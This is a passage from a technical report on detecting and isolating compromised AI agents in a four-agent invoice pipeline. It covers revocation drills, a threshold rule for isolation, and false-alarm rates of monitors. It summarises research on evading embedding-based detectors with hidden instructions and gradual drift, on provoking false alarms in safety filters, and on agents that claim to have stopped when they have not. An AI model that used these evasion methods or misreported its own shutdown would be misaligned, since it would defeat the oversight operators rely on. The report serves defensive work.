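3. Look in the logs of the accounting system, the mail server and the memory store for the last action that each accepted from the matcher or its sub-agent. The time from the order to the latest of these is the observed revocation delay.
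4. From another computer, try each of the matcher's credentials with a harmless look-up, including any copies it gave to sub-agents. Keep trying until every service refuses, or until the longest token lifetime has passed.
5. Check whether anything restarts the matcher, and whether it has left behind scheduled jobs or new accounts.

The evidence should come from the outside services, because the matcher can claim that it has stopped when it hasn't, and a gateway can confirm an order that another service hasn't carried out. The result also shouldn't depend on the agent's obedience. The company can check this by running the drill once with a message telling the matcher to stand down and once without. If the matcher loses access only when it gets the message, the drill has tested whether the agent complies rather than whether the company's controls work.

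Many companies would have to improve their logs before they could measure a delay of 35 seconds, or even an hour, in withdrawing access. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing records of agents' work and found that the records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

Homeland Security Newswire argues that the drill must also cover agents working as a team, and cites the Hugging Face agents as an example of what single-agent tests can miss. In the group drill, all four invoice agents should be running under a normal load. Before the order, the tester has the matcher write a different harmless phrase in each place it can write to. After the order, the tester searches the other agents' contexts for those phrases. If one turns up in the payer's context an hour later, the matcher's words are still reaching the payer, and the phrase shows which route they took.

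The tester should also check whether another agent picks up the matcher's unfinished task or uses its credentials. A test that stops all four agents at once is also useful. If sub-agents have their own identities, the system may have to revoke several hundred, which may take longer even if it can revoke one in seconds.

The withdrawal time to report is that of the slowest service. If nine services refuse the matcher within a minute but the tenth accepts its token for an hour, the matcher can keep using the tenth service for that hour. The acceptable delay depends on the deadline. Eurasia Review suggests requiring that people can stop an AI system's harmful actions "within the time the mission requires". For the invoice company, a 15-minute delay does little harm at 10:00 but could be too long at 11:50, just before the payer prepares its payments.

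A good result soon goes out of date, so the company should repeat the drill whenever it adds a tool, a sub-agent or a shared folder. The drill also shows little about an agent that is trying to get around the controls, unless the testers simulate such an agent.

### What the delays mean for each response

A rule at the tool gateway may put partial isolation into effect within seconds. The isolation can be incomplete, though, because the matcher keeps running and can use any token or route the operator has missed. For an agent with a handful of tools and its own short-lived credentials, a successful drill would be good evidence that partial isolation works. The Hugging Face case suggests that partial isolation would be a poor choice for large numbers of capable agents that share infrastructure.

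An outright stop works better against channels the operator doesn't know about, but it doesn't cancel tokens that scripts, sub-agents or thieves may hold. The operator also has to find every copy, and OpenAI took ten days to find the last one. The operator should therefore revoke access as well, but can stop the agent before the revocation is finished.

Correction suffers most from delay because the agent also keeps its access while the operator diagnoses the problem. If diagnosis takes 20 minutes, the agent in the example has time for 600 more actions. Removing the bad text may not be enough, because inference servers often store intermediate results for text they have already processed, to save work on the next request. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of 63 cases in which the harness had discarded part of an agent's work but the server kept these results. In 25 of them, the stored results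 changed a decision that the discarded text should no longer have affected. Rebuilding the stored results fixed every case, so an operator who corrects the matcher should also have the server rebuild them.

If detection and decision take up most of the time, acting earlier would improve all three responses more than revoking access faster. Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, such as the alert that OpenAI's staff set aside on 27 June, and some alerts like it will be false.

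## How sure one must be before isolating an agent

How much evidence an operator needs before isolating an agent depends on how much harm each mistake would do. For example, isolating an invoice-matching agent over a false alarm would delay a morning's invoices, but waiting for proof of a real compromise might let improper payments go out at noon.

### The decision rule

Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised, H the harm that isolation averts if the agent is compromised, and D the disruption that isolation causes if the agent is sound. On average, isolating the agent averts pH of harm and causes (1 − p)D of disruption. Isolation is therefore worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

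p > D / (H + D)

Suppose that fully isolating the matcher costs $1,000 in late invoices and staff time if it is sound, and prevents a $19,000 loss if it is compromised. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of compromise is above 1,000 / 20,000, or 5%. An operator who thinks the matcher is 94% likely to be sound should still isolate it, because that leaves a 6% chance that it is compromised.

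The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to D, so rough estimates are often good enough. If the operator thinks H is between 5 and 50 times D, the threshold is between 2% and 17%, so a 30% suspicion is enough to isolate the agent.

H includes only the harm that isolation can still prevent. Once the payer has sent the money, H may be close to zero, however sure the operator is. Revoking access slowly or missing a channel also lowers H, which raises the threshold. The rule weighs only average losses, so a company that one bad payment could bankrupt should act on weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

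### Why most flagged agents may be sound

Estimating p is harder, because a flagged agent can be much less likely to be compromised than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised and that a detector flags 95% of compromised agents and 2% of sound ones. Among 100,000 agents, it would flag 95 of the 100 compromised agents and 1,998 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged agents, or about 4.5%, would be compromised.

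The operator would isolate about 21 uncompromised agents for each compromised one, so isolating every flagged agent is worthwhile only if H is at least about 21 times D. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still lack a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

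In this example, a detector that caught every compromised agent would raise the chance that a flagged agent is compromised only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 32%. When compromise is rare, a company usually gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attacks.

The starting rate of compromise matters just as much. If 1 in 50 agents that read outside mail is compromised, the same alert from the same detector means the agent has a 49% chance of being compromised. The invoice company should therefore take an alert about the reader more seriously than one about the reporter. For the matcher, the most useful figure may be the share of the company's past unexplained account changes that turned out to be fraud.

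### Milder isolation on weaker evidence

The harm a false alarm does depends on the response as well as on the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests ways of finding AI agents that employees run without permission, notes that each of its false alarms takes up a few minutes of a security analyst's time, but if the response is a notice that an employee must acknowledge, it interrupts someone who did nothing wrong.

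The next table applies the rule to several responses to the matcher. The dollar figures are again invented, and the levels are the isolation levels described earlier. The last column gives the probability above which a response is better than the milder one in the row above.

| Response | H | D | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the previous row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
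| Refuse risky actions (level 1) | $4,000 | $20 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Hold messages and hide recent entries (level 3) | $18,000 | $300 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Isolate fully (level 5) | $19,000 | $1,000 | 5.0% | 41% |
| Stop all four agents | $20,000 | $4,000 | 16.7% | 75% |

At 4.5%, holding the matcher's messages is easily worthwhile, but full isolation isn't. At 10%, full isolation would be better than doing nothing, but holding messages would still be better. An operator who checks only whether a response is better than doing nothing will often choose one that is too severe.

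Anthropic uses a similar approach in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks risky tool calls before they run. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer, so a false alarm usually means just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the model and prompts a person to decide what to do. If no person is available, it ends the process.

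The limits let evidence build up before the severe response, but in a long session, false alarms alone can reach the limit on total blocks. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, an uncompromised agent would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked calls on average. A limit on blocks per hundred calls would avoid this.

### How well detectors do

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on coding agents that strayed from their tasks, for example by copying out secrets or giving themselves extra permissions. The test used 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. Each detector processed a run one step at a time, without access to later steps.

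| Detector | Clean runs flagged | Rogue runs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | 5.6% | 95.4% |
| 847 text patterns | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural limit | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| Text patterns first, then the judge if unsure | 44.4% | 75.9% |

The judge performed by far the best, with 89% of its detections coming within three steps of the first rogue action. The text patterns fired an average of five steps too early because they matched harmless code. An operator who relied on them would have isolated many agents before anything had gone wrong.

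Felicia and colleagues estimate that 60% of the judge's alerts would be true if 8.1% of runs were rogue, as in their larger test set. If 1 in 1,000 runs were rogue, only about 1.7% of alerts would be true, and H would have to be nearly 60 times D. Another model, o4-mini, caught 88% of rogue runs and flagged only 0.9% of clean ones, which would lower the required ratio to about 10. The false alarm rates are uncertain because the judge flagged only six of 108 clean runs (5.6%) and o4-mini flagged one. In addition, language models wrote the runs, which were tidier than real logs.

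Anthropic's figures come from real work but count tool calls rather than agents. On 10,000 calls by its employees, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5%. A second, slower check of the blocked calls reduced this to 0.4%, but the two checks together missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If errors were independent, a sound agent making 100 checked calls would still have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. That is tolerable when a false alarm only leads to a retry, but it makes the checks a poor trigger for full isolation.

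An outside test of the same product with deliberately vague requests gave much worse results, with 19.8% false alarms and 81% of dangerous actions missed, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The article is a second-hand summary, the test covered only 253 actions, and another Anthropic model did much of the labelling. Still, the results are a good reason for a company to measure false alarms on its own agents before setting a threshold.

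Formal monitors, which check a record of an agent's actions against exact rules, also raise many false alarms. They catch most attacks but flag 29.3% of harmless runs, according to a result cited in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

*AgentShield* (2026) uses traps instead. In the invoice pipeline, a trap could be a fake supplier record that no real task requires. *AgentShield* tested for false alarms by running 97 ordinary tasks five times each with no attack. Those 485 runs make a large test for this field, but even with no false alarms, it couldn't rule out an actual false-alarm rate of nearly 0.8%. At that rate, if 1 agent in 1,000 were compromised, about nine in ten alarms could be false.

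### Hostile messages that look ordinary

Published detection rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries to hide. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) studied this in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They looked at detectors that, like INFA-Guard's, turn each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjust it to reflect the messages of neighbouring agents. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A typical detector of this kind scores each adjusted embedding and flags the agent if the score is below zero. It may then block the agent's message or give it less weight.

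In earlier tests, attackers wrote long, pushy messages while uncompromised agents exchanged short, factual ones. The messages differed so much that a detector could separate them without learning the exact limits of ordinary messages. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker can exploit this imprecision.

Suppose a detector accepts any message that scores zero or more, every ordinary message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. A message at distance d from an ordinary one then scores at least γ − Ld, so the detector accepts every message within γ/L of an ordinary one. If γ is 2 and L is 10, it accepts any attack within 0.2 of an ordinary message. Training on obvious attacks tends to produce a large γ, which increases this distance.

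The researchers tested whether a harmful message can fit inside that gap, since the proof doesn't show that it can. They gave the attacker control of some agents in a group that answered questions together. In one attack, the compromised agents changed their position gradually over several rounds. In another, they put a short instruction inside an otherwise ordinary message. In the third, they encouraged the uncompromised agents to disagree, so that ordinary messages varied more and a hostile one stood out less.

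The table gives the percentage of general-knowledge questions that the group answered correctly when running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. GUARDIAN is an embedding-based detector that follows a conversation across rounds, and G-Safeguard is the older defence that INFA-Guard was compared with. The last column gives the results for the researchers' own proposal.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence scores |
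| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Obvious attack | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Gradual change | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Hidden instruction | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Sown disagreement | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

Both older defences helped against the obvious attack but did worse than no defence against the hidden instruction. This may be because the attacker's messages were on average 0.156 from those of sound agents, while sound agents that disagreed were 0.162 from one another. A detector that looks for outliers could therefore remove a sound agent with a minority view and keep the attacker. On maths problems with another small model, Qwen3-4B, however, both older defences raised accuracy under these attacks by more than six points.

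Zhang and colleagues propose using the model's confidence as another signal. Before each word or part of a word, a model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, and its confidence is low when these are spread widely. The defence averages confidence over the points in a message where it is lowest, then either blocks low-scoring messages or shows the score to the other agents so that they can give those messages less weight.

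This worked better against every attack in the table, but the signal fades as agents repeat one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is about as good as guessing, confidence fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third when nothing was blocked, and embeddings fell from 0.60 to 0.50. Early blocking kept confidence at 0.75 in the third round. Waiting can therefore leave the operator with weaker evidence, especially in groups where every agent talks to every other. The signals lasted longer in a chain like the invoice pipeline.

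The attacks imitated the embeddings of ordinary messages but did not try to imitate their confidence, so an attacker who knew about the new defence might do better. Confidence is also a poor guide to honest mistakes. The matcher could copy a fraudster's account number with complete confidence, and a sound agent struggling with a badly scanned invoice might look suspicious. The results measure accuracy, but the operator would need a false-alarm rate to use the decision rule.

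### Making a sound agent look compromised

An attacker can also try to cause a false alarm. Someone who wants to delay a company's payments may find it easier to get the matcher isolated than to take it over. If the matcher is the agent that catches fraudulent invoices, isolating it could also make a later fraud easier.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that attackers can cause false alarms in language models' safety filters, which refuse requests they judge unsafe. The researchers assumed that an attacker could add short text to a template that a user's software attaches to every request. In their strongest attacks, adding about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an openly available filter, refuse over 97% of legitimate requests. The added text could look like harmless nonsense to a person.

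Those attacks relied on access to the filter's internals. Against GPT-4o, which the researchers could only query, they got fewer than 16% of requests refused. The models are now old, and the tests covered request filters, not the isolation of agents. But a company that isolates an agent whenever a similar filter fires would let an attacker use the same 30 characters to get the agent isolated, which is much more disruptive than having requests refused.

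A provoked alarm also makes the estimate of p less reliable. In the base-rate example, the alert was informative because the detector flagged compromised agents 47.5 times as often as sound ones. If an attacker can make it flag 95% of sound agents too, an alert no longer helps distinguish compromised agents from sound ones, and p falls from 4.5% back to the base rate of 0.1%.

The alert may still show that someone is sending hostile text. If the suspicious sentence is in an email that the reader agent has just opened, the company can remove the email from the pipeline and check whether the agent did anything unusual afterwards. That disrupts less work than isolating every agent that receives hostile mail. An agent's accusation also shouldn't be enough to isolate another agent, because a compromised agent could use accusations to remove sound ones.

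Making the filter tougher may not solve the problem. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tried two existing protections, which reduced the attack's success, but the filters then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused over 10% of ordinary ones.

### Second signals, isolation that expires and prompt review

One remedy is to require a second signal before a severe response. Suppose the operator adds a detector that catches 90% of compromised agents and flags 5% of sound ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. If both fire, the chance of compromise in the base-rate example rises from 4.5% to 46%. But requiring both signals catches only 85.5% of compromised agents, compared with 95% for the first detector alone. A sensible middle course is to hold the matcher's messages after one signal and isolate it fully after two.

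It is hard to make two detectors independent. If both read the same email, one sentence might set off both, and the second alert would add almost no evidence. Anthropic's design gives its two checks different inputs. One scans the results of tool calls for hostile instructions. The other sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so neither a hostile web page nor the agent's own arguments can reach it directly. For the matcher, a phone call to the supplier on a number already on file is a better second signal than another model, because the call can reveal whether a change of bank is honest or fraudulent even when the matcher behaves identically in both cases.

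Another remedy is to let isolation expire. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2003) proposed this for worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. In January 2003, the Slammer worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, too fast for people to inspect each suspect. Under the proposed method, the network blocks a computer's suspicious traffic at once but restores it after a fixed time, even if nobody has inspected the computer. A new alarm starts a new period of isolation.

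In a simulation of 75,000 vulnerable computers, each alarm isolated a computer for ten seconds. An infected computer set off an alarm after about five seconds of activity, and a healthy one about twice a day. A computer spends roughly λT / (1 + λT) of its time isolated, where λ is its rate of alarms and T is the length of each isolation. An infected computer was therefore isolated about two-thirds of the time, and a healthy one only about 20 seconds a day. The worm spread at about a third of its normal rate. With an hour of isolation per alarm, each healthy computer would have lost nearly two hours a day.

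Repeated alarms are also useful evidence. In the simulation, an infected computer typically set off another alarm within seconds of release, while a healthy one took about 12 hours. The difference may be less clear for agents, because an uncompromised invoice-matching agent could set off the same false alarm every time it handles a supplier with strange invoices.

Short isolation is useful against harm that grows with time, such as an infection spreading between agents. It slows the spread and gives staff time to act, but it doesn't remove the infection. It does little to stop a single irreversible action, because a compromised matcher can wait ten seconds and then send the false account number. Zou and colleagues also assumed that all computers behave alike, which doesn't really fit four agents with different jobs.

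For the matcher, isolation could expire in stages. Unless someone renews it, full isolation might ease after 15 minutes to holding only the matcher's messages, and ordinary invoices might go through after another hour. Any message that changes a payment detail would stay on hold until a person confirmed it. A false alarm, whether accidental or provoked, would then delay most of the work only briefly.

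Prompt review also lowers D, since a sound agent gets its access back sooner, but it takes a lot of staff time. In the base-rate example, reviewers would have to check about 22 alerts for each compromised agent they found, which would take nearly two hours at five minutes per alert.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention when nearly every alert is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's commands during coding tasks. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

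Anthropic ran the study to support its own product, and the testers were busy with other work, so a trained reviewer with a log and a phone would probably do better. The decline over a session is still a reason to limit how many alerts any one person handles. The company could also occasionally add a known bad case to the queue to check whether the reviewer catches it.

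## Whether the other agents can carry on

The disruption from isolating the matcher depends largely on how well the payer and the reporter can work without it. Saul describes companies that improvise containment during an incident and do more damage than the attacker. Killing one agent can corrupt data that later steps rely on, and isolating the database that stores agents' memory can take a whole service offline.

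### How one isolated agent stalls the others

Suppose the operator puts the matcher's messages and memory writes on hold at ten. If the payer's harness sets no time limit on a request to the matcher, the payer stops at the first invoice without a result, and the reporter then waits for the payer. The matcher may also have locked a supplier's record just before the hold, and nobody else can edit that record until someone releases the lock.

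The reader's harness may keep resending invoices instead. If the reader sends one invoice a minute and its harness resends each unanswered one every 30 seconds, after an hour 60 invoices are waiting and the harness is sending 120 messages a minute. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem in *MAS-FIRE* by flooding agents with copies of the same message. In MetaGPT, a system in which several agents write software together, fixed code filtered out the copies, and the agents still solved more than 93% of the tasks they could solve without the fault. A harness without such a filter would pass every copy to the model, which costs money and fills the context.

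Missing inputs can do more harm than waiting because they might go unnoticed. At noon, the payer might treat an invoice with no result as one that isn't due. It might also fill the gap itself, for example by using an account number from an old message. The reporter would then give the finance staff a total that looks normal but is wrong.

The orchestrator, the program or agent that assigns work to the others and collects their results, can make things worse. An isolated matcher looks much like a crashed one, so the orchestrator may start a copy with the same memory and credentials, which undoes the isolation. It may also rerun the whole morning's work, and the payer could then pay some invoices twice. Under partial isolation, the matcher still responds to routine checks that it is running, so the orchestrator may treat it as merely slow and keep giving it invoices.

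### How often a chain stops

The more agents a piece of work must pass through, the more often isolation will interrupt it. If a run needs all n agents and each has probability q of isolation during the run, the chance of an interruption is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of ten agents has an independent 2% chance of being isolated during a run, the chance that at least one is isolated is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. At the same rate, the four-agent invoice pipeline would stop in about 8% of runs. The 2% is an invented figure, but false alarms alone could produce a rate that high.

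Now suppose each of the ten agents has a spare, which also has a 2% chance of being isolated, independent of the first agent's. A position in the chain is empty only if the operator isolates both, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Across ten positions, the chance of an interruption falls to about 0.4%.

A spare agent is rarely fully independent of the agent it replaces. A spare that runs on the same model is likely to follow the same hidden instruction, and a detector that wrongly flags the first agent's habits will probably flag them in the spare too. If the agents share a memory, the spare will read the same poisoned note. If they read the same email, a false but plausible account number can mislead both, even if they run on different models. They may also share a credential, in which case revoking it disables both.

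The next table keeps the 2% chance for the first agent and varies how often the operator has to isolate the spare as well.

| Chance of isolating the spare, once the first agent is isolated | Ten-agent runs interrupted |
| --- | --- |
| 2% (independent) | 0.4% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 18.3% |

A spare agent that half the time shares the weakness of the agent it replaces prevents only about half of the interruptions. A company with a limited budget may gain more from a few spares that differ substantially from the agents they replace than from a near-identical spare for every agent.

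Running the spare on a different model can help against hostile instructions. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, a checking agent received an instruction to trust another agent's answers unconditionally. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 6% of the tasks it had solved before, because the checker obeyed. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model that often ignored the instruction, it still solved 71%. So the stronger model isn't always the better spare. If the problem is a false fact, the spare needs a different source of information, such as the signed contract that lists the supplier's bank account.

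Chains are unusually fragile. If five agents each answer the same question and the majority answer counts, the team can lose two of them and still have three matching votes. If each agent has the same independent 2% chance of being lost, fewer than three would remain in less than 1 run in 10,000. Most experiments on isolating agents use teams more like this one than like the invoice pipeline.

### What happened when researchers cut agents off

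In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents answer questions over three rounds while linked in a chain, tree, star or random network. Some agents were attackers, with hostile instructions, misused tools or poisoned memories. After each round, a neural network estimated which agents were under attack, and the software cut those agents' outgoing links.

In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, 29.1% of agents gave wrong or malicious answers at the start of a prompt attack. By the third round, the share was 45.9% without the cuts and 27.5% with them. In a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the share rose from 24.7% to 74.4% without the cuts and to 29.1% with them. The cuts mostly kept the share near its starting level, as expected, since they stop the spread but don't correct the attackers' own answers.

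On these questions, the average reduction was about 18 percentage points in chains and trees and about 25 in the better-connected star and random networks. But under tool attacks, cutting links increased misbehaviour among Claude 3.5 Haiku agents in all four networks. In the chain, for example, the share that misbehaved rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. One possible explanation is that some cuts blocked messages from uncompromised agents that had been limiting the attack.

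The defence, trained on teams of eight, also worked in much larger teams. It reduced the share of misbehaving agents from 50.8% to 11.5% in a team of 65, and from 22.8% to 2.2% in a team of 80. Wang and colleagues claim to recover over 40% of performance under prompt injection, but this seems to refer to the fall in misbehaving agents, not a rise in correct team answers. Their charts show the accuracy of the majority answer. Without the defence, some DeepSeek-V3 and Llama teams in well-connected networks got fewer than half of the common-sense questions right.

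Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation*, give clearer figures for task success. They tested a flat team of five equal agents and a hierarchy in which two reviewers commented on the work of five answerers. One agent argued persuasively for wrong answers. To find it, the software works in three steps:

1. A separate language model scores each message as 1 if it contributed to the recipient's next answer, −1 if the two conflict, and 0 if it made little difference.
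2. Each agent in the last round gets 1 if it agreed with the team's final answer and −1 if it didn't. Working backwards, the software multiplies each message's score by its recipient's score and averages the results to get the sender's score.
3. If an agent's score, averaged over the rounds, differs from the other agents' scores by at least 1.5 on average, the software cuts off its messages.

If four agents score 0.8 and the fifth scores −0.9, the fifth differs from the others by 1.7, so the software silences it. An attacker stands out with a very low score if all the other agents distrust it, and can stand out with a very high score if it has persuaded them.

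The table gives accuracy on academic questions in five subjects, with agents running on GPT-4o.

| Condition | Flat team | Hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 89% | 88% |
| One hostile agent, no defence | 76% | 79% |
| Messages cut by Wu and colleagues' method | 86% | 87% |
| Messages cut by G-Safeguard | 85% | 86% |

In the flat team, the hostile agent lowered accuracy by 13 points, but silencing the suspect brought accuracy back to within three points of normal. In a separate test with no attack, the defence changed the flat team's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the hierarchy's from 87% to 89%, differences small enough to be due to chance.

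One agent working alone got 83% of the same questions right, so the other members could easily do without the missing one. The flat team did worse than a lone agent when the hostile agent was still sending messages.

*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and isolates whole groups. It estimates how risky each agent is and how easily an attack could spread through each link, then removes dangerous links and separates compromised groups from the rest. Against malicious injections, it reduced toxicity by 58% on GPT-4o, with a success rate above 90%. Isolating a group makes sense when its members have already influenced one another, but in the invoice pipeline, isolating the matcher and the payer together would stop all automatic payments.

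Teams of agents also tend to exchange more messages than they need. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025) randomly removed links between four GPT-3.5 agents answering academic questions. Removing 10% to 30% of the links did not harm performance and improved it by up to 2.83%. Their system, AgentPrune, learns which links matter during a short trial and permanently removes the rest. Existing agent systems processed 28% to 73% less text with AgentPrune and performed comparably. When the researchers attacked the agents, AgentPrune improved their performance by 3.5% to 10.8%.

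Those results are encouraging for teams in which every agent talks to every other. If four agents speak in a fixed order and each can send to all those after it, a round has six links, and removing 30% of them removes about two. A four-agent chain has only three links, and losing any one of them stops information from passing from the first agent to the last.

The agents in these experiments could also work without their neighbours. In Wang and colleagues' design, every agent receives the original question as well as the other agents' messages. The payer, however, never receives the original invoice, so it can't work out what the matcher would have written.

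### Which teams tolerate a faulty agent

Other researchers have left a faulty agent in place to see which teams can still work well despite its mistakes. Their results help an operator judge how dangerous it is to leave a suspected agent running, but they don't show what happens when an agent stops sending messages.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six systems with two to five agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors directly into its messages. The other agents didn't know. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones.

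Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to the agent at the top, which sees several attempts at the same sub-task and can reject a bad one. The comparison may exaggerate this advantage, because one linear system and one flat system handled only programming, the task that suffered most, while both hierarchical systems handled all four tasks. Across the systems, performance fell by 22.6% on programming, 9.9% on maths, 5.4% on judging texts and 4.7% on translation. Matching invoices is probably closer to programming than to translation, because one wrong digit makes the result useless.

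Jia and colleagues also found that linear designs handled faults poorly. They inserted 15 kinds of fault into three systems and counted how many previously solvable tasks the agents could still solve. When the fault was a plan that nobody could carry out, MetaGPT, which works in a fixed sequence, still solved 44% to 56% of these tasks. Table-Critic, in which one agent checks answers and sends bad ones back, still solved over 89%. When the fault was an instruction to trust other agents blindly, MetaGPT solved none. Some of the difference between the systems may come from their tasks, since MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic answered questions about tables.

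The faults that removed information were the closest to a missing agent. With these faults, Camel, a system of two agents that pass work back and forth, kept about 67% of its tasks. MetaGPT kept over 90% because later agents could look up what they needed in a shared pool of messages. But an operator who suspects poisoned memory may have to close that pool just when the other agents need it.

How a team divides its information may matter as much as how its agents are linked. *MESA* (2026) measured how often an attack on one link succeeded, averaged over several models. In a customer-service task, the rate was about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh, where every agent is linked to every other. In a debate task, the average reached only 7%. The customer-service agents each held different facts, so one corrupted message could mislead the supervisor. The debaters all had the same question and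 could check one another. The invoice pipeline resembles the customer-service team.

These averages alone aren't enough to choose a structure. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found no single pattern across models. With Qwen3-VL, a star had a harm rate of 37%, compared with 20% to 21% for a chain and a mesh. With Llama 70B, the mesh was the worst, at 36%. With GPT-5.4, the rate was 3% or below in every structure. The older experiments used much weaker models than GPT-5.4, so structure may have less effect in a pipeline built on current models.

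### Keeping the invoices moving

The invoice company can't restructure its pipeline as a debate between agents, but it can prepare the other agents to work without the isolated one. Most of the measures below are ordinary software engineering.

The harness should report the matcher as "isolated", a status separate from "running" and "failed". The orchestrator should then stop sending work to the matcher and should not restart or copy it. The status should come from software that the matcher can't control, and other programs should check that it is genuine, because an attacker could otherwise remove an uncompromised agent by sending a false notice. The models should receive only a notice that no result is available, as with refused tool calls.

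If the matcher hasn't returned a result after ten minutes, the payer could put the invoice in a held queue and move on to the next one. The reporter must wait longer for the payer than the payer waits for the matcher, or it will report a failure while the payer is still recovering. The reader's harness can double the wait before each resend, for example waiting 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 minutes before it stops trying. That makes five attempts in 31 minutes, compared with 62 at a fixed 30-second gap.

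A fresh copy of the matcher that replaces the isolated one needs an empty context, its own credentials and a copy of the memory from before the first suspicious entry. It should run on a different model if the company has one. The operator should keep the suspicious email away from it and start it on invoices from suppliers whose details haven't changed. If its results match the isolated matcher's drafts, staff can release ordinary invoices with more confidence. Agreement on the new account number would be little evidence that the number is genuine if both agents got it from the same email.

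A clerk standing in for the isolated agent can check 40 invoices between ten and noon, at three minutes each. If 100 are waiting, the clerk should start with those due that day and those with late-payment penalties. The clerk should work from the original invoice and the company's records, because a summary by the matcher could contain the same error.

The other agents could carry on with a reduced service. The payer could keep paying invoices that match an approved purchase order, are below a set amount and are payable to an account that staff have already checked. Ordinary code can enforce those rules without a model. The reporter could send its usual summary with a line giving the number and value of invoices on hold. The reduced service must check payments at least as strictly as the normal one, or an attacker could provoke a false alarm to get a fraudulent invoice through.

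If the matcher was not compromised, its harness can resume from the last invoice it saved. If the matcher was compromised, the operator needs a state saved before the hostile text entered the matcher's context.

Catching up can take longer than the isolation. Suppose 40 invoices arrive each hour and the matcher can process 60. After two hours of isolation, 80 invoices are waiting, and the matcher has spare capacity for only 20 an hour. The backlog would take four hours to clear, or less if a substitute or a clerk had done part of the work.

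Saul advises companies to decide all this beforehand. For each part of an AI system, they should write down which business function it supports, how they could contain it (by revoking, rolling back, isolating, disabling or replacing it with a fallback), and what each option would cost the business. He recommends testing the plan in a discussion exercise that includes the engineers and the owners of the business functions. For the invoice company, the plan might begin like this:

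| Isolated agent | What stops | What can continue | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | Extraction of new invoices | Matching of invoices from before the suspicious period | Staff enter urgent invoices by hand |
| Matcher | New results | Extraction, and payments from results that staff have checked | A clean substitute or a clerk |
| Payer | Automatic payments | Extraction, matching and reporting | Staff pay urgent invoices through the bank |
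| Reporter | The daily summary | Everything else | A fixed report from the accounting system |

Preparation also makes it reasonable to isolate an agent on weaker evidence. If a substitute and a clerk cut the cost of wrongly isolating the matcher from $1,000 to $200, the 5% threshold in the earlier example falls to about 1%.

### Work that the operator must hold

The payer and the reporter can't just continue with what they already have, because some of it came from the matcher. The operator should hold any unfinished work that used, directly or indirectly, something the matcher produced after it may first have gone wrong. If the payer combined several of the matcher's results into one batch of payments, the operator has to hold the batch or remove those payments from it.

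The matcher may have gone wrong well before the alert at ten. As with its memory entries, the operator can start from the last payment run that staff checked, then go further back if investigators find an older cause. For the matcher, that leads to the following decisions:

- **Payments drafted from this morning's results** stay on hold until a clerk or a clean substitute has matched the invoices again.
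- **Payments to the supplier with the new account number** stay on hold until someone has confirmed the account by phone, even if the invoice itself is from an earlier run.
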